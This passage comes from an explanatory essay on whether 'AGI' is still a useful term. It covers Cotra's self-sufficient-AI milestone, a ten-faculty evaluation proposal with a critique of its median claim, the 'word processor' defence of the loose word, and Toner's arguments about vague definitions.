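Someone who believes AGI already exists could find the first sentence obvious and the last one absurd. If everyone said "AGI", that person and Cotra would appear to agree.

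Cotra's milestone depends on what people build as well as on what AI can do. An AI that could run a power station will not be self-sufficient if people never give it the robots. Cotra sees this as an advantage. She expects companies to automate their own supply chains as soon as they can, and thinks anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future. It may also be hard to tell when the milestone has been reached, because she expects a period when nobody knows whether the few remaining human workers are essential.

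Precise terms also tend to depend on a theory. Cotra chose hers because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and an economist might have little use for it. In *Is there actually a reason to use the term AGI/ASI anymore?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor describes trying to define AGI better and finding that every attempt relied on a view about which abilities would be decisive. "Transformative AI" avoids this because it doesn't mention abilities, but the same contributor notes that few people use it.

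### Ten scores in place of one word

Another remedy is to keep the subject but drop the single verdict. Morris and colleagues did this with levels. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) goes further by giving each system a profile across ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

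Testing a system would take three steps:

1. Give it a wide range of private tasks for each faculty, and have outsiders check the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of adults under the same conditions.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of the people the system beats.

Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, Burnell and colleagues do not add the ten results into a single score. A hospital could check a system for the faculties it needs without deciding whether the system is AGI, although Burnell and colleagues say it should also test the system on the hospital's actual work.

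Burnell and colleagues say that a system whose profile is above the median in all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but it doesn't follow for all ten together. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be below the median in all ten. Mental abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share would be larger, but still less than half. If a system were just above the median in every faculty, most people would therefore outperform it in at least one.

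Nobody can draw a complete profile yet, because good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. The paper's example profiles are of imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues also test the whole product, including its built-in tools, and admit that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when she picks up a calculator. They observe that people use "AGI" as shorthand for various highly capable systems, but they still use the term themselves and call AGI a "critical milestone".

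### The case for a loose word

Defenders of "AGI" can accept nearly all of these criticisms and still want to keep the term. The blog post *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) compares it to "word processor". Anyone who hears that a program is a word processor has a good idea of what it does and whose work it changed, even though "processing words" doesn't work as a scientific category, since typewriters did some of it and people are still paid to do the rest. The post argues that AGI makes sense in the same way, even if it is a poor scientific goal.

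The comparison between "AGI" and "word processor" is helpful but imperfect. People could learn what "word processor" meant by looking at one, and anyone who misused the term would soon find out, but people disagree about whether any AGI exists.

A better argument for keeping the loose word is that precise terms tend to lose their precision. Searle defined "strong AI" carefully, but within a few decades people were using it to mean any very capable machine. If "self-sufficient AI population" became popular, companies would have the same reasons to stretch its meaning. A loose word also helps people who disagree about how AI will develop find each other and argue, which would be harder if they all used their own terms. Even Toner accepts that "love" and "justice" are useful words despite being vague.

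Toner argues that vagueness is harmless only while listeners understand roughly the same thing. She imagines three people discussing AGI who mean very different things by it: one means OpenAI's o3 with tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, consciousness included. In an earlier post, she preferred "human-level AI" because it sounds vaguer than "AGI", so readers are more likely to ask what it means.

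*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* suggests keeping the word but asking, whenever a decision depends on it, who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who checks whether a system meets it and who can change it. A conference name doesn't require these questions, because nobody has to decide whether a machine qualifies. A forecast or a law needs at least a clause defining the word more exactly than "most economically valuable work".
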